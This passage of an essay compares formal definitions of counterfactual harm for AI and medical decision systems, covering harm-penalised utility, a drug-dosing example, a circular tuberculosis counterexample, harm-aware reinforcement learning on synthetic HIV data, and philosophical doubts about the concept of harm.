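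A variation on the two treatments shows why the result holds. Suppose a designer knows that treatment 2 kills allergic patients, and so gives deaths after treatment 2 a lower score. The agent then chooses treatment 1. Now suppose that in another population treatment 1 kills allergic patients instead, and each treatment still saves 80%. Every number that J depends on is unchanged, so the agent still chooses treatment 1, which is now the harmful treatment.

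The theorem needs an exception for objectives that always favour the default action. The default counts as harmless, so an agent that never does anything else can't be needlessly harmful. The theorem also establishes only that a bad change exists, not how likely it is or how much harm would follow.

Within one known environment, a factual objective can do as well as the harm-penalised utility. Once the causal model is fixed, h is a function of the action, context and outcome, so a designer could write the right penalties into J, but those penalties become wrong when the environment changes. Richens and colleagues prove that the harm-penalised utility is never needlessly harmful in any environment, but they assume that the agent has a correct causal model of each environment. The guarantee is also modest because it holds for any λ above zero, so an agent that would accept 100 units of harm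 for 102 of benefit satisfies it.

A penalty for every object that has moved since the agent began is a factual objective, so the theorem applies to it. A penalty with an inaction baseline is exempt because it depends on what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but this doesn't make it a measure of harm.

### A lower dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues tried their method on aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia. They used other researchers' statistical model, fitted to data from several randomised trials, to predict how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. They treated this improvement as U and a dose of zero as the default.

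The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the maximum effect, a little more average improvement brought much more harm, so a slightly lower dose could halve the expected harm while reducing the average effect by 0.2%, or cut the harm by 90% while reducing the effect by 2%.

"Harm" here means that a patient's symptoms end up worse than they would have been without the drug. The calculation leaves out side effects such as nausea, because U contains only symptoms. It also assumes that the random part of the model represents something about each patient that would stay the same at any dose. Trials can't check this, because they can't observe the same patient at two different doses at the same time.

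The drug example also illustrates the theorem. In the original model, a penalty on variance favours lower doses, much as harm aversion does. But if outcomes vary widely among untreated patients and the drug makes them more alike, the same penalty favours a dose that is less effective and more harmful than the one with the greatest average effect.

### Three treatments in a circle

In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) argue that medical algorithms shouldn't try to minimise this kind of harm. Their invented example has three options for people with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. The numbers in brackets rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

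| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die within a year (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics (2) | 1/2 recover, with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

A trial of strong antibiotics against no treatment would show these proportions but not which patients would have died untreated. The drug harms a third of patients if those patients are all among the ones who develop resistance, and half if they are all among the ones who recover. The trial therefore shows only that the harm rate is between 1/3 and 1/2, and a larger trial wouldn't narrow the range.

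Even so, strong antibiotics help at least as many people as they harm. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. A doctor who follows these two results would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. She would end up with a treatment that leaves at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would.

The circle appears because the rule counts how many patients do worse, ignores how much worse, and changes its point of comparison at each step. The harm-penalised utility avoids it by giving every option one score against one default. But the agent's choice then depends heavily on the default. If the ranks serve as utilities, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5, so any move away from the default brings as much harm as benefit on average. An agent with any harm aversion would therefore keep whichever option its designer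 chose as the default.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to call a treatment harmful only if its expected utility is lower than that of standard care. Trials can establish this, and the resulting rankings are never circular. But this definition makes the two treatments with 80% survival equally good, and the difference between them was the reason for wanting a measure of harm. The ranking also depends heavily on the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud give one plausible scale on which strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last, and another on which the order is reversed.

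### Harm over a series of decisions

The harm-penalised utility covers one decision, but the agents in the gridworlds make many. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends the idea to a series of decisions. In its opening example, four patients each have surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in four of the eight cases the patient does worse than she would have on medication, a harm rate of 1/2. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and reduces the harm rate to 1/4.

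Their method subtracts a penalty from the outcome Y at each step:

R = Y − β · HR

The harm rate (HR) is the probability that someone in the patient's current state does worse with the chosen action than with a reference action. A standard learning algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest total of these adjusted outcomes. A variant replaces the harm rate with the expected size of the loss.

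To estimate HR from medical records, Li and colleagues calculate the average and spread of outcomes for each action in each state. They then need to know how a patient's outcome under one action relates to her outcome under the other. They represent this by a correlation, ρ, and, assuming bell-shaped distributions, obtain

HR = Φ((r′ − r) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′))

where r and σ are the average and standard deviation for the chosen action, r′ and σ′ are those for the reference action, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

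No data can settle the value of ρ, because only one of the two outcomes is observed for each patient. Suppose the chosen treatment is better by 1 point on average and both standard deviations are 1. The same records are then compatible with a harm rate of 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if ρ is 0.5, and zero if ρ is 1. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values to see whether the conclusions change.

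They tested the method on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients with 60 months of measurements each. The agent chose among four combinations of drugs, one of which was the reference. These are the results with ρ at 0:

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No harm penalty | 6.06 | 0.268 |
| β = 3 | 5.32 | 0.122 |
| β = 5 | 5.11 | 0.081 |
| β = 7 | 5.10 | 0.065 |
| Random choice | 3.36 | 0.339 |
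| Treatments in the data | 3.35 | 0.383 |

Across all the values of ρ that Li and colleagues tried, the two larger penalties cut the harm rate by 58% to 76% and lowered the outcome by 13% to 19%. They describe the outcome as comparable, which seems generous for a loss of that size. Still, every harm-aware policy did far better on both measures than the treatments in the data.

The test of ρ seems to show how the assumption about ρ changes what the agent learns, but not how much it changes the true amount of harm. The harm rates for the three policies without a penalty are identical at every value of ρ, even though the formula makes them depend on ρ.

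Like a stepwise inaction baseline without rollouts, the penalty compares only the immediate effects of the latest action. If a drug works well this month and damages the patient's liver next year, next year's comparison starts from a patient whose liver is already damaged. The agent still has a reason to avoid the drug, because the damage makes later outcomes worse, but the harm rate never includes the loss. Conversely, a painful operation that prevents years of illness counts as harm in the month it takes place.

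### What each method needs

| | Harm-penalised utility | Li and colleagues | Relative reachability and attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the world | A causal model of how this person would have fared under the default | Records that include everything affecting both treatment and outcome, plus an assumed ρ | A simulator of what follows a no-op, and of what the agent could do afterwards |
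| Knowledge of value | The person's utility | A score for each outcome | None, or a set of reward functions that can be random |
| Point of comparison | A default action chosen for the case | A reference action or policy | A baseline, usually the same for every task |

The difference in the first row is smaller than it appears. When chance is involved, as with the person who might knock over a vase, a side-effect penalty also depends on what would have happened on that occasion. Designers of gridworlds can know this because they built the world, but a doctor's software can't have the same information about a patient.

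The real saving is in the second row, though it is also the reason relative reachability can ignore a patient's agony.

Designers of either kind of objective also have to choose the point of comparison. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern object that if the default is no treatment, a hospital that treats nobody does no harm. They instead take being cured as the default level of well-being, and compare each treatment with all the alternatives. Treatment 2 then harms the 20% of patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% die on it and four-fifths of those would have survived on treatment 2. Giving no treatment harms 46%, because half the patients die and at least one of the two treatments would have saved 92% of them.

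This removes the incentive to do nothing. But Richens and colleagues reply that people usually measure a medicine's harm against a placebo, and would call treatment 1 less effective than treatment 2 for some patients rather than harmful to them. Both descriptions are reasonable, depending on the purpose. A regulator deciding whether to license a drug wants the comparison with a placebo, while the family of someone who died on the worse drug will care about the comparison with the better one.

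### Adding up harm across people

*Quantifying Harm* gives several reasons to hesitate before measuring harm to a population by adding up each person's expected harm, although this is the obvious way to extend a measure of harm to one person.

One problem concerns chance and arises even for a single patient. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable with a well-being of 0.5, where 0 is death and 1 is full health, and surgery would cure her completely but has a 1% risk of killing her. With surgery, her expected well-being is 0.99. If the default is full health, the expected harm is 0.5 for medication and 0.01 for surgery. If she has grown used to her condition and the default is 0.5, medication causes no harm and surgery causes an expected harm of 0.005. An agent that minimised harm would therefore refuse her the operation in the second case. Beckers and colleagues regard this as an advantage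 because it captures the idea that one shouldn't gamble with something good enough, though a patient who wanted the operation might disagree.

People also don't weigh small probabilities in proportion to their size. Suppose driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash per trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves it. Most people would still choose the faster car, even if a death counts as a million times worse than a quick trip is good. To match this preference, Beckers and colleagues apply a weighting function that can treat very small probabilities as zero.

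That may describe drivers accurately, but it is a questionable rule for programming the cars. Over a billion trips, the faster setting would kill about 500 more people, and a weight of zero would leave those deaths out of the calculation. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers will have to decide how far to follow people's actual attitudes.

Beckers and colleagues use the same device on a puzzle from Norcross. One premature death seems worse than five million headaches. Five million headaches seem worse than five million one-in-a-million risks of death, since people readily drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. But five million such risks seem worse than one death if they come from a poisonous gas. Beckers and colleagues answer that people ignore the familiar risk of driving and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas, so the two sets of risks don't count as equally harmful and the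 rankings don't form a circle. But each set would be expected to kill five people, so this answer does more to explain the judgements than to justify them.

A plain total also ignores who suffers the harm. A policy that does 1 unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 seems worse if they all belong to one poor minority than if they are randomly spread across the population. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a fixed penalty whenever the average harm to some group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. The designer has to list the groups in advance and can include every set of five people or fewer, which would protect individuals from bearing all of a policy's harm.

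Beckers and colleagues consider a hospital that could kill a healthy passer-by, Billy, and use his organs to save five patients. Adding up well-being favours killing him. They say that minimising harm forbids it if the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, because killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. This works only if the patients' current state includes the fact that they are dying. If their default is to stay alive as they are now, death leaves them below it, and killing Billy would have prevented that. By the paper's own definition, sparing Billy then harms all five. If being alive but gravely ill is worth 0.3, Billy's healthy life is worth 1 and death is worth 0, sparing him causes a total harm of 1.5 and killing him causes a harm of 1. Minimising the sum of harms therefore favours killing Billy, though the group penalty could still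 protect him.

### Should designers do without harm?

These difficulties fit Bradley's view of harm. He calls it a "Frankensteinian jumble" and says that better-behaved notions should replace it, in a passage quoted in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. According to De Villiers-Botha's summary, he argues that omissions and preemption defeat even the most plausible account, the counterfactual comparative one. If the best account fails and the others do worse, the concept itself may be at fault. Johansson and Risberg quote his conclusion that harm should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once believed burning things released.

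Some philosophers, including Hanna, Johansson and Risberg, reply by defending an account of harm. Bradley may also have set the standard too high. He lists seven requirements for a theory of harm, but Rabenberg finds only five of them unobjectionable. Folland (2025), in *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm*, examines the sceptics' claims, including that the concept is defective and that harm has no moral significance, and argues that none of them is a good reason to give up the concept.

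Norcross keeps the word "harm" but lets its meaning vary with the context. *Some Acts Really Harm* objects that someone could then say that he truthfully called an act a harming yesterday, although it was not one. Norcross answers in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025) that an account which already sounded familiar wouldn't have been worth proposing.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern give a more practical answer. Laws already rely on the concept of harm, and the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times. People can apply such a law with an informal understanding of harm, but an autonomous system has none, so someone has to supply a definition. They believe their definition handles the philosophers' examples, and they count it as a strength that people can disagree about the default against which an outcome is compared. For example,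 when a hospital's software misses an operable tumour, the patient's family may compare the result with what a human doctor would have found, while the hospital may compare it only with what the software could have achieved.

Anyone who gives this answer accepts part of Bradley's point. If the verdict changes with the default, the formula defines a family of measures, and "harm" refers to whichever one suits the occasion. Richens and colleagues are open about this. The notion of "deaths that would not have occurred without the drug" is clear, and a designer can use it without deciding whether it is what harm really is.

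A designer who accepted Bradley's advice would put several terms into the objective instead of looking for a single correct harm term. For a hospital robot, these might be the pain it causes, the deaths that would not have occurred without it, and the treatments it owed patients but failed to give. Each would need its own data and point of comparison, and people could argue about each separately. The designer would still need to set weights or an order of priority for cases where avoiding a death means causing pain.
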